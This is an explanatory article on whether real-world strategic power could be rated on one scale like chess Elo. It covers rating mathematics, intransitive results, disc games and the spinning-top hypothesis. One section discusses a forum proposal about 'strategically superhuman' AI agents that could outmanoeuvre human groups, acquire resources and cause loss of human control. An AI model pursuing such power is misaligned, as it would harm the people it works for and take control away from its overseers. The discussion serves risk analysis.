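# Can real-world strategic power be measured on a single scale, like game ratings?

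## What a game rating is and what "strategic power" means

An Elo rating is a number given to each player of a game so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the international chess federation, followed in 1970, and versions of the system now rank football teams, tennis players and AI chatbots.

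Chess ratings place every player on a single scale. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, at 2,804 in December 2026. A strong club player is rated about 2,000 and almost always loses to a player rated 2,800. If governments, companies and AI systems had similar ratings, anyone could compare two numbers to predict which side would probably get its way when their aims conflict. Talk of "great powers" and "superhuman" AI draws on this idea, as do forecasts that one state or AI developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world if it chose. Whether strategic power can be rated this way depends on how ratings work and what power is.

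### From results to a number

Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the ratings of players A and B. In the form that *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) gives for the current Elo system, A's expected score against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The 10 and the 400 are conventions that set the size of a point, so a player who leads by 400 points has an expected score ten times the opponent's. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) call the scale "arbitrary". FIDE looks up expected scores in a table based on Elo's original assumption of a bell curve, but the table and the formula nearly agree over most of the range.

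Suppose A is rated 2,000 and B is rated 1,800. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. FIDE's table also lists 76% for a 200-point gap. Because a draw counts as half a point, A could score 76% over 100 games by winning 76 and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

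$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's actual score and $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating. FIDE uses a $K$ of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2,400. If both players have a $K$ of 20 and B, the weaker player, wins, B gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, because B's expected score was 0.24. A loses the same number. The ratings are now 1,985 and 1,815, and A's expected score in the next game is 73%. If A had won, as expected, A would have gained only about 5 points and B would have lost as many.

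These unequal stakes make the ratings stabilize. If A does score 76% against B, with no draws, then over 100 games A gains about 5 points in each of 76 wins and loses about 15 in each of 24 losses, so the gains and losses cancel. If A does better than that, A's rating rises until they cancel again.

The same model is older than Elo's system. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each competitor a positive strength $w$ and set the chance that A beats B at $w_A/(w_A + w_B)$. Taking the logarithm of the strengths and rescaling it gives the Elo formula, in which a 200-point lead means a strength about 3.2 times as great. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once to find the strengths that make them most probable, while Elo's system updates ratings after each game. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*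 that each Elo update is a small step towards the same fit.

AI models already have ratings like these. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why the site switched from updating Elo ratings after each vote to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, by then more than 130,000. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players improve and decline. Most language models don't change after release, so the order of the votes should not matter, and Elo had made the ratings unstable. But the votes measure which answers people prefer, so a model with a high Arena rating isn't necessarily good at getting its way.

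The formula gives an expected score for any two rated players, even if they have never met. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400 and should score 91% against C. This is a strong assumption, because it requires the gaps between players to add up and rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

The other is that a rating contains more information than a ranking. In March 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of about 350,000 players below 2,000. Each player gained 40% of the distance between their rating and 2,000, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, a Chess.com report, so their order stayed the same. But two players who had been 100 points apart were now 60 points apart, and the stronger one's expected score fell from 64% to 59%. Even a perfect ranking of the world's governments by power would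 lack the gaps between ratings that are used to predict results.

### What chess supplies

Chess meets several conditions that are easy to overlook because the game's rules and its federations take care of them.

Chess ratings are based on one fixed game, though FIDE has to decide which time limits to allow. For years it required at least 120 minutes of thinking time in any rated game with a player of 2,400 or more. For 2026 it began to let some faster events, with 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, count towards the same standard rating. One could object that fast and slow chess reward somewhat different abilities, but the board, the pieces and the aim are the same in both.

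The players also start level. Both sides in chess get the same pieces, however rich they are. White moves first, which helps a little, but alternating colours evens that out, so a difference in results can only come from a difference in play. When Jones (2021) rated AI players of the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, each pair of programs played 1,024 games, and each program moved first in half of them.

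A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and everyone agrees on the result. FIDE does not rate unplayed games. There are also many games to rate. FIDE publishes a newcomer's rating only after that player has faced at least five rated opponents, and it revises the list every month.

The last condition is a connected pool of players. Ratings are relative, and Jones notes that adding 500 points to every player's rating leaves all the predictions the same. In Hex, on boards small enough for a program to play perfectly, Jones could fix the scale by setting perfect play to zero. Chess has no such anchor, and nobody has proposed one for statecraft. If two groups of players never meet, adding 500 points to everyone in only one group would not contradict any game result. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti state that estimating the ratings is impossible in such a case.

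Ratings can mislead when a group of players has few games against outsiders. Claude Bloodgood, an inmate of a Virginia prison, reached 2,759 on the American chess rating list by 1997, second in the country, by playing fellow prisoners. Critics accused Bloodgood of rigging the games. Bloodgood denied it, and had warned the chess federation that closed pools inflate ratings. Either way, the rating did not measure how Bloodgood would have done against the country's grandmasters.

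Chatbot Arena had a milder version of the problem. LMSYS found that the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that should give the older version 57% of the votes between them. Users may have preferred the older version, but the site had retired it in the summer, so it had never faced the models that arrived later, and the users and their questions might also have changed. To find out whether users did prefer it, the site had to bring it back and collect new votes, which is impossible for a past state such as the Ottoman Empire.

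Even with all these conditions in place, the scale is least reliable for the widest rating gaps, because players so far apart seldom meet. The formula expects a 2,800 player to score 99% against a 2,000 player, and FIDE's table rounds the expected score up to 100% for any lead above 735 points. The statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), found very few games with gaps that wide, so he looked at players rated between 2,600 and 2,799 who faced opponents below 2,000. Over 15 months there were 199 such games, and the stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The formula would have predicted at least 97%, and more for the wider gaps, which is a small error but one that matters at this range.

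ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that until October 2025 FIDE treated every rating lead above 400 points as a lead of 400, and that Nakamura gained nine points by winning all 11 games against opponents rated no higher than 2,250. FIDE then dropped the cap for players rated 2,650 and above. Sonas estimates that a grandmaster who scores a typical 12½ out of 13 against very weak opposition would have gained five points under the old rule and loses five under the new one, so the choice of rule determines whether the same result raises or lowers the rating. People who describe a future AI system as far above every human organisation are making a claim about very large gaps, where even chess has little data.

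### Skill, resources and power

Chess players start with equal resources, so a chess rating can represent skill alone. Outside games, we have to distinguish strategic skill, resources and strategic power. Strategic skill is how well an actor chooses and carries out plans with a given set of resources. Resources are what the actor starts with, such as money, people, weapons, computing power, territory and allies. Strategic power is the ability to get what one wants when others resist, and it comes from skill and resources together. A record of who got their way reflects power, but we can't tell from it alone how much of the success came from skill and how much from resources.

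Political scientists can count each side's resources, but the side with more sometimes loses. David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), called this "the paradox of unrealized power" and compared two explanations. The usual example is the American defeat in Vietnam. One explanation is that the loser lacked the skill or the will to use what it had, which Baldwin thought analysts accepted too readily. The other is that the loser's resources suited a different kind of contest, like "a great bridge hand" in a poker game. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but do nothing to win over villagers in a distant country. In some settings they do harm, since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

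For Baldwin, a statement about power is incomplete until it specifies, or at least implies, who is influencing whom and with respect to what. A chess rating of 2,800 makes sense on its own because the contest is always a game of chess against the opponent across the board. A rating of 2,800 for France would also need to specify whom France is influencing and on what issue. If the bridge-hand explanation is right in most cases, measuring skill and resources separately would not be enough, because the worth of a resource changes with the contest.

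The same questions apply to a proposal about AI. In early 2025 benwr, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that the usual milestones, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", don't identify the abilities that would cause humanity to lose control of its future. Benwr suggested watching instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI systems that are better than even the most capable human groups at acting strategically in the real world. An agent can qualify without being good at everything. For example, if it can't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand, it can pay or persuade someone else to do it.

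Benwr does not claim that a rating scale for strategic power exists, although this sounds like a threshold on one, with the best human groups at, say, 2,800 and the dangerous agents above them. Benwr concedes that skill at strategic action depends on context and "isn't a single capability any more than 'intelligence' is a single capability", but currently thinks it includes at least the ability to model and predict people and groups, social skills from persuasion to coalition building, and robust planning and resource acquisition over years. Chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills, but in different proportions. "The best groups of humans" is therefore a clear standard only if some groups perform best across the different kinds of contest. When asked whether the idea is as vague as the milestones it would replace, benwr says yes and hopes to make it more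 precise.

The comments under the post show where it needs to be more precise. One commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop, neither aligned with human interests nor deliberately restrained, that has little money and does little with it. The commenter objected that humanity would surely not have lost yet. The commenter's own post, *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, is about systems capable of sophisticated strategic thinking and analysis. If strategic power means that capability, the objection is a good one, because even a brilliant thinker on a laptop may achieve little.

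Benwr replied that the definition concerns action in a real situation, not reasoning. Under this definition, an agent on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on the level of the most capable human groups, and an AI system sealed inside a simulation that cannot affect the outside world has no strategic power. The commenter remained unsure, writing that the most capable groups of people are not all that powerful without resources either, though a system with better strategy than humans and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

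The reply saves the definition, but it makes "strategically superhuman" a description of power, so the same software can fall short of the threshold on a laptop and pass it with a large bank account. Testing the software alone could not settle whether it qualifies. The Rubik's Cube example makes skill and power even harder to separate, because an agent with money can pay for skills it lacks, which a chess player cannot do during a game.

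Another commenter pointed out that the standard rises if people use AI tools themselves, because the best human groups get stronger. An agent that would have beaten them last year may not beat them now. Benwr accepted this and gave crowdfunding as an earlier invention that let people coordinate in new ways, but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the improvements. Chess ratings are also relative to the pool of players, so a player whose skill stays the same drops in rating when everyone else improves.

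### What a single scale of power would need

Rating governments, firms and AI systems the way FIDE rates chess players has four requirements. First, the results must be consistent. If one actor tends to beat a second, and the second tends to beat a third, then the first should tend to beat the third, by about the margin the other two results imply.

A single scale of strategic power has to weigh skill against resources, because real rivals almost never start out equal. It has to show how much better a side must plan to make up for having half the money or a tenth of the soldiers, and the answer must not change completely from one kind of contest to the next.

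Ratings are only reliable if luck doesn't hide the difference in strength. In chess, a 76% favourite can lose one game and still show the difference over a season. Two states may fight only one war in a century, and if a 76% favourite loses it, nobody can tell from the result alone whether the estimate was wrong or the less likely outcome happened.

A rating also requires enough comparable contests to calculate it from. FIDE requires five games before it will publish a rating, all played under the same rules against rated opponents. To rate governments, someone would first have to decide whether a war, a trade negotiation and a struggle over a seat on an international body count as the same game or as three different ones.

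## When results can be summed up in one number

Rating 100 players takes 100 numbers, but a full table of how they do against one another has 4,950 entries, one for each pair. The ratings can replace the table only if its entries follow a regular pattern. A ranking requires less regularity than an Elo rating does.

### Three degrees of consistency

Suppose A beats B in 60% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and there are no draws. The results are transitive if A also beats C more often than not. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) defines strong transitivity as requiring A's chance of beating C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two chances, here 70%.

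Additivity fixes A's chance of beating C at a single value. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so A's odds against B are 60/40, or 1.5, and B's odds against C are 70/30, or about 2.33. In Elo's formula the logarithms of the odds add up, which is the same as multiplying the odds, so A's odds against C must be 3.5, a chance of about 78%.

| Condition | A's chance against C | What it provides |
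|---|---|---|
| Transitive | more than 50% | a ranking in which each player tends to beat everyone below |
| Strongly transitive | at least 70% | a ranking that total scores are enough to reveal |
| Additive | 78% exactly | ratings whose differences predict every pairing |

Additive results are always strongly transitive, and strongly transitive results are always transitive, but neither holds in reverse.

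If results are transitive and no pair is exactly even, there is one order in which every player tends to beat everyone lower down. Finding that order may require looking at individual pairings, but under strong transitivity, counting wins is enough. Strong transitivity means that if A tends to beat B, A is also at least as likely as B to beat any third player. So if everyone plays everyone, A's expected number of wins can't be lower than B's. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that the order by total score matches the true order whenever strong transitivity holds.

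*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of results if and only if the results are additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero for every three players. If even one trio breaks this rule, some prediction will be wrong. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of strongly transitive tables, where the players are in a very clear order, that one-number formulas still fit poorly.

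### A clear order that Elo reverses

Without strong transitivity, Elo can get the order of players wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which this happens. In one of them, A beats B and C each 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time, so the correct order is A, B, C.

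Suppose all three players now play each other equally often. A's expected total from one game against each opponent is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's is 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, and C's is 0.50. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings stop drifting when each player's predicted total equals the actual total, so a higher total always means a higher rating. Solving for the ratings puts B 77 points above A, and A 155 points above C.

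| Pairing | Actual chance | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 39% |
| A beats C | 55% | 71% |
| B beats C | 95% | 79% |

The predicted totals are all correct, but each individual prediction is off by 16 points. More games would not reduce these errors, since these are the ratings that unlimited games would produce.

The reversal doesn't require extreme win rates. If A beats both opponents 55% of the time, B overtakes A once B beats C more than 65% of the time. If A beats both 60% of the time, B must beat C more than 80% of the time. A is safe at the top only if it wins at least two-thirds of its games against each opponent.

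A state like A would have a slight edge over every rival, while a state like B would crush weak neighbours but lose to A slightly more than half the time. An index of power based on overall records would rank B first, so anyone using it to find the state that could prevail over all the others would wrongly pick B.

The absence of cycles guarantees a ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that a rating will fit the results, as the table for A, B and C shows. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles when language models played Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and persuasion, and describes this as an optimal condition for Elo. That finding shows that the models can be ranked, but not that Elo ratings would fit their results.

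### How the choice of opponents changes the ratings

In the examples so far, every player has played every other player equally often. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that unless results are additive, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet, and the same three players show how much the schedule can change the ratings.

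If A and C never meet, Elo can fit the other two pairings perfectly. It rates A 35 points above B and B 512 points above C. That order is right, but the formula gives A a 96% chance of beating C when the true chance is 55%. If A and B never meet, their ratings depend only on their games against C, and B ends up 477 points above A. The formula then gives B a 94% chance of beating A when the true chance is 45%.

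Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players leads to exactly one set of final ratings, so settled ratings are not evidence that the model behind them is right. A chess federation can reduce the problem by organising tournaments in which everyone meets. But governments and firms choose many of their own opponents, and a government that fights only weak states has a record much like B's in the second schedule.

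Near-copies of a player distort ratings in a similar way, because they make one type of opponent more common. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies deserve the same rating. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which each strategy beats the next 99% of the time and scissors is entered twice. Rock then gets the highest rating because it usually beats both copies of scissors, and paper gets the lowest because it usually loses to both. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of AI teams trained to play simulated football, raises the same concern and reports three teams whose results against one another were not transitive.

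Adding copies of a player can make Elo's predictions less accurate even when the results contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. These results are strongly transitive, so Elo ranks the players correctly. With one of each player, the fitted ratings give A a 78% chance of beating C, already below the actual 90%. With ten copies of B, that falls to 63%, because games against B now make up nearly all of A's and C's records.

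Anyone rating states would have to decide whether to count an alliance of thirty states as one player or thirty, and that choice would change the ratings of states outside it, even though those states had not changed. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which scores each player against a mixture of opponents chosen so that no other mixture beats it on average. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second copy of scissors leaves the ratings the same, because the two copies share the weight that one had before. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this protection from two-player contests with a winner and a loser to games with any number of players, whose interests may partly coincide. Such games are closer to world politics.

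Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging can ignore most of the available data and is sensitive to which players are included. They prefer voting methods, which treat each contest as a ballot, but Marris and colleagues point out that this discards the margin of victory. Such a method can identify the leading player without giving the chance that the leader beats a particular rival.

### Two numbers for each player

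Another response is to keep predicting individual games but give each player more than one number, such as separate ratings for attack and defence. This helps only if the formula makes a player's numbers interact with the opponent's. If it adds up each player's ratings with fixed weights, the sum is again a single rating.

The multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues does this. Each player keeps an ordinary rating $r$ and gets at least one extra pair of numbers, $c$ and $d$. The log-odds that A beats B become

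$$r_A - r_B + (c_A d_B - d_A c_B)$$

The term in brackets can represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the formula on seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. One AlphaGo version beat another 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The formula with one extra pair of numbers predicted all three favourites correctly, with win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%.

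Bertrand and colleagues drop the ordinary rating and start from the bracketed term alone, which defines what they call a disc game. Each player has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the log-odds that A beats B are

$$u_A v_B - v_A u_B$$

Each player can be drawn as a point $u$ units across and $v$ units up from a centre. A player then tends to beat everyone who lies less than half a turn anticlockwise around the centre. If all the points lie on one side of a line through the centre, anticlockwise order ranks the players from strongest to weakest, and the results are transitive. If the points surround the centre, that order loops back to where it started. For example, three players spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, borderline cases aside, a disc game is either transitive or has a cycle running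 through all its players. Elo is the special case in which every $v$ equals 1.

Disc games are useful because any table of log-odds is a sum of them. A table for 100 players splits into at most 50 disc games, and at most one of these is transitive. This is because in a transitive disc game, some fixed combination of $u$ and $v$ is positive for every player. The method splits the table so that lists of numbers from different disc games are orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply them player by player and add up the products, the total is zero. Two lists of positive numbers can't be orthogonal, since their products always add up to more than zero. So a table of results contains at most one underlying order, and the rest of it consists of cycles.

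When the largest disc game is the transitive one, we can rewrite it so that every $v$ is positive. Bertrand and colleagues call the ratio $u/v$ a player's strength, written $s$ here, and call $v$ the player's consistency. The log-odds that A beats B are then

$$v_A v_B (s_A - s_B)$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, by a margin that depends on how consistent both players are. A very consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones.

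For the three players whose order Elo reversed, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce all three results. A is the strongest player but by far the least consistent, so A's games against anyone are close to 50-50. Other values would fit equally well, and six numbers can easily match three results, so the fit doesn't prove the model is right. Still, the model separates A's strength from A's consistency, which Elo merges into one rating. Multidimensional Elo would also fit the table, but it would first assign the misleading ordinary ratings and then treat whatever they don't explain as cyclic, although these players have no cycle.

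### Tests on chess and StarCraft II

Bertrand and colleagues applied the method to two large collections of human games. One held more than 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess, among more than 40,000 players. In each game, one player was rated at least 2,400 and the other at least 2,200. The other collection held more than 1.7 million tournament games among 20,000 players of StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies.

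Most pairs of players had rarely or never met, so Bertrand and colleagues looked only at pairs that had played many games against each other, and varied the minimum number. In chess, the largest disc game was fully transitive when they required more than 80 games per pair. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess even when they required more than 200, but they still count both games as transitive.

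This is good evidence that strong chess players can be ranked in order, but it concerns only the largest component, and smaller cycles may remain. Pairs who have played each other more than 80 times are also unusual, so requiring more games per pair reduces noise but leaves a smaller, less typical group.

StarCraft players could be in a fairly clear order overall and still be impossible to place on an Elo scale. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) report that more than 70% of all trios of players violated transitivity in the model that best predicted their StarCraft II data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier StarCraft result, because their condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. It requires every player to do better against the lower-ranked of any two opponents. The trio of A, B and C breaks that rule without a cycle, since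 C wins 45% of games against A and only 5% against B, who ranks lower.

The clearest gains in predicting unseen match-ups come from artificial tables. Bertrand and colleagues blended a pure Elo game with a pure cycle in different proportions, hid 20% of the entries and had each method fill them in. Converted from squared errors, the typical misses in percentage points were:

| Share of Elo in the blend | Elo | Disc games, two numbers per player | Disc games, four numbers per player |
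|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | under 1 | under 1 |

Two numbers per player hardly help in the even blend, because one disc game can represent either the order or the cycle, but not both. Four numbers can represent both. The disc method also predicted results better than Elo, on average, when tested on tables of results from games between computer programs. Its advantage was clearest in games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker. Extra numbers did not improve the predictions for Connect Four, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

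Full tables like these are rare outside a laboratory. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, used eight real datasets, including online chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and votes comparing language models. They first tested Elo's model by fitting ratings to one part of each dataset and checking whether those ratings added any information to a fresh fit on the rest. If Elo's assumptions held, the earlier ratings would add nothing, but in all eight datasets they added more than chance could explain.

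Tang and colleagues then had several systems predict each game from the games before it. A one-number system, either Elo or a close relative, made the best predictions in every dataset except the card game Hearthstone. They attribute this to sparse data. A system with more numbers per player can describe real results more accurately, but it needs more games to estimate those numbers, and the average StarCraft player in the data had only 39. The Hearthstone data had 27 competitors with more than 4,600 games each, which was enough for the extra numbers to improve the predictions.

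Major powers have far fewer than 39 comparable contests, so a single number may predict their results as well as any more elaborate model, even though the model behind it is false. But that is a low standard, because Elo beat the alternatives in Scrabble with an error of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for tossing a coin. Tang and colleagues also warn that when pairings are uneven, Elo can rank players incorrectly even if their results are transitive.

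### Telling a cycle from chance

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, often appear by luck. If three equal players each play the other two once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so about a quarter of such trios will look like rock-paper-scissors even though no player has an advantage over another. Three wars that formed a cycle would therefore be very weak evidence of a real rock-paper-scissors relationship.

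The classical test, which Kendall and Smith published in 1940, counts the cyclic trios and checks whether there are more than chance would produce, but it often misses inconsistencies. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 players with ten games per pair and built inconsistencies into two of the trios. The classical test detected the problem in 8% of runs. Their own test, which adds up the squared differences between the actual average margins and those the best-fitting ratings imply, detected it in 82%.

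The new test rejected additivity in American professional basketball in all nine seasons examined between 2015 and 2025, though only narrowly in 2023–24. Singh and Davidov call the departures "cyclical", but they apply the word to any three teams whose margins don't add up, even if the teams don't tend to beat one another in a circle. Changes to teams during a season could also produce these departures.

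Singh and Davidov also prove that their test can detect an inconsistency only if some players form a closed loop of matches, for example if A has played B, B has played C and C has played A. If A and C have never played each other, some set of ratings will fit the record perfectly, whatever the results were. Sparse records of international conflict may therefore look consistent simply because they contain few loops.

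Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a paper from September 2026, developed a test that doesn't assume Elo's formula. It adapts a method from Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, for separating the orderly part of a set of results from the cyclic part. Chawla and colleagues studied what language models prefer, not how well they play, but the steps would work for any large table of wins and losses:

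1. Work out each item's average share of wins and put the items in that order.
2. For every trio, measure how far the top item's chance against the bottom one falls short of what strong transitivity requires, and average the shortfalls.
3. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' average scores into a chance of winning. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls as the gap widens.
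4. Simulate 1,000 new tables from that curve, with the same number of comparisons for each pair, and measure the average shortfall in each.

If almost none of the simulated tables has a shortfall as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to choose between pairs of jokes, pairs of people in a moral dilemma, pairs of cities by population and pairs of isotopes by half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was too large to attribute to chance, and it persisted when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

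The test can miss problems because it ranks players by average score. It would rank the three players whose order Elo reverses as B, A, C. B's 95% chance against C is higher than B's chance against A or A's chance against C, so the measured shortfall would be zero.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices mix several orderings, each consistent on its own. Contests for power could produce cycles in the same way. Suppose three states rank A, B, C in war, B, C, A in trade and C, A, B in diplomacy. If the higher-ranked state always wins and each pair meets equally often in all three fields, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of their contests. No single ranking fits this combined record, even though one fits each field perfectly.

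## How far real games follow a single order of strength

Cycles like the one among the three states are easy to construct on paper, but how much they matter for ratings depends on how often they occur in practice, especially among the strongest players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles are common at middling levels of skill and rare among the best. The "real world games" of the title are games that people play, such as tic-tac-toe, chess, Go and StarCraft II, rather than games that theorists invent to make a point, and the paper isn't about world affairs.

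### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues expect the strategies in a real game to form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and width represents how much the strategies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in between, so they expect the most cycling among strategies of middling strength.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that a game holds people's interest only if practice improves their results, so experienced players have to beat beginners fairly reliably. This gives the spinning top its height. People also like a game to have several styles of play, each good against some styles and bad against others, which produces the bulge. Czarnecki and colleagues think style matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. The lower tip consists of strategies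 that try to lose, and it is narrow because very few strategies lose to everyone.

If this is right, a single rating works better for champions than for average players. That would help us measure strategic power, because the most important comparisons are between the most capable governments, firms and AI systems.

A strategy here means a plan that fixes a move for every position that could arise. Even tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ strategies, so nobody can check the shape by listing them all.

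### An enormous cycle in Go

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist. Their theorem depends on how much information the players can exchange through their moves while either side can still win. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so $n$ bits can pick out one of $2^n$ numbers. If each player can send $n$ bits before the result is settled, any pattern of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies occurs somewhere in the game.

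The proof is a recipe for building such strategies:

1. Number the strategies and write a table of who should beat whom.
2. Make each strategy use its opening moves to spell out its own number in code.
3. Make each strategy read the opponent's number and look up the result for that pair.
4. Make the side that should lose let the other side win.

A Go board has 361 points. Black and White can leave the centre empty and each fill its own fixed half of the other 360 points with stones. Each player can do this in more than $2^{1000}$ different orders, so the order can encode which of $2^{1000}$ strategies the player is using. After these 360 moves the board always looks the same. Black then either resigns or plays in the centre and wins, depending on a table of which strategy beats which. The table can arrange the strategies in a cycle, where each beats the next and the last beats the first,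 so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a number with 302 digits.

By the same method, tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In ten minutes of StarCraft II, players can send each other at least 36,000 bits through tiny movements that don't affect the fight. Rock-paper-scissors allows no messages, because the first move decides the result.

These strategies play very badly. They use 180 moves to encode a number instead of fighting for territory, and then some of them resign according to a fixed table. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle of the spinning top, above strategies designed to lose, and doubt that any human would play like this.

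The theorem also does not prove the main claim, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that cycles exist but not how they are spread across levels of skill. Because it covers any pattern of wins and losses, it proves equally well that Go contains $2^{1000}$ strategies in perfect order of strength. The same argument would apply to diplomacy or war, where the two sides can exchange many signals before the outcome is settled, but it would not show whether competent governments form cycles.

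A calculation for tic-tac-toe by Czarnecki and colleagues comes closer to the main claim. Among players that look a fixed number of moves ahead, the cycle length guaranteed by the theorem falls quickly as players look further. But a guaranteed minimum can be far below the true figure. In a small game they invented, the theorem guarantees a cycle of only four strategies, yet the game has more than 140 cycles.

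### Nash clustering and the nine games

To measure the width of the top, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced a method called Nash clustering:

1. Play every strategy in a sample against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Find a mixture of strategies that no strategy beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
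3. Put every strategy that has a share in the mixture into the top cluster.
4. Remove that cluster and repeat with the remaining strategies until none are left.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays each option a third of the time, so all three form one cluster. If we add a fourth option that forfeits every game, it forms a second cluster. When strategies follow a strict order, every cluster has one member. Large clusters therefore suggest cycles, and the order of the clusters gives the height. The best mixture of strategies in a cluster at least breaks even against any cluster below it, although some individual strategies may lose to ones in lower clusters.

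Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games. Eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players were simple programs. Some searched up to nine moves ahead, some ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games before each move, and some searched for ways to lose. The researchers made 50 versions of each setting with different random choices, then removed duplicates, which left about 1,000 programs per game.

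The ninth game was StarCraft II, represented by 900 agents from the league that trained AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the game's Grandmaster level. New agents in this league learned by playing against earlier ones, and some, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others.

All nine games showed the expected profile, with the largest clusters of strategies at middling strength. The top wasn't always a single strategy, since even 3×3 Go had clusters of several strategies among its strongest players. Training experiments also fitted the hypothesis. Each started with a group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, but in almost all the experiments, groups above a critical size reached the strongest ones.

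The researchers' sampling method weakens this evidence, because search depth affects the variety of agents as well as their strength. A program that looks no moves ahead plays at random, so its 50 versions are all different. One that looks nine moves ahead can search to the end of any tic-tac-toe game, so its 50 versions should be identical, and removing duplicates would leave only one. Some of the narrowing at the top could therefore come from the sampling. Czarnecki and colleagues aimed for even coverage but say their procedure doesn't guarantee it.

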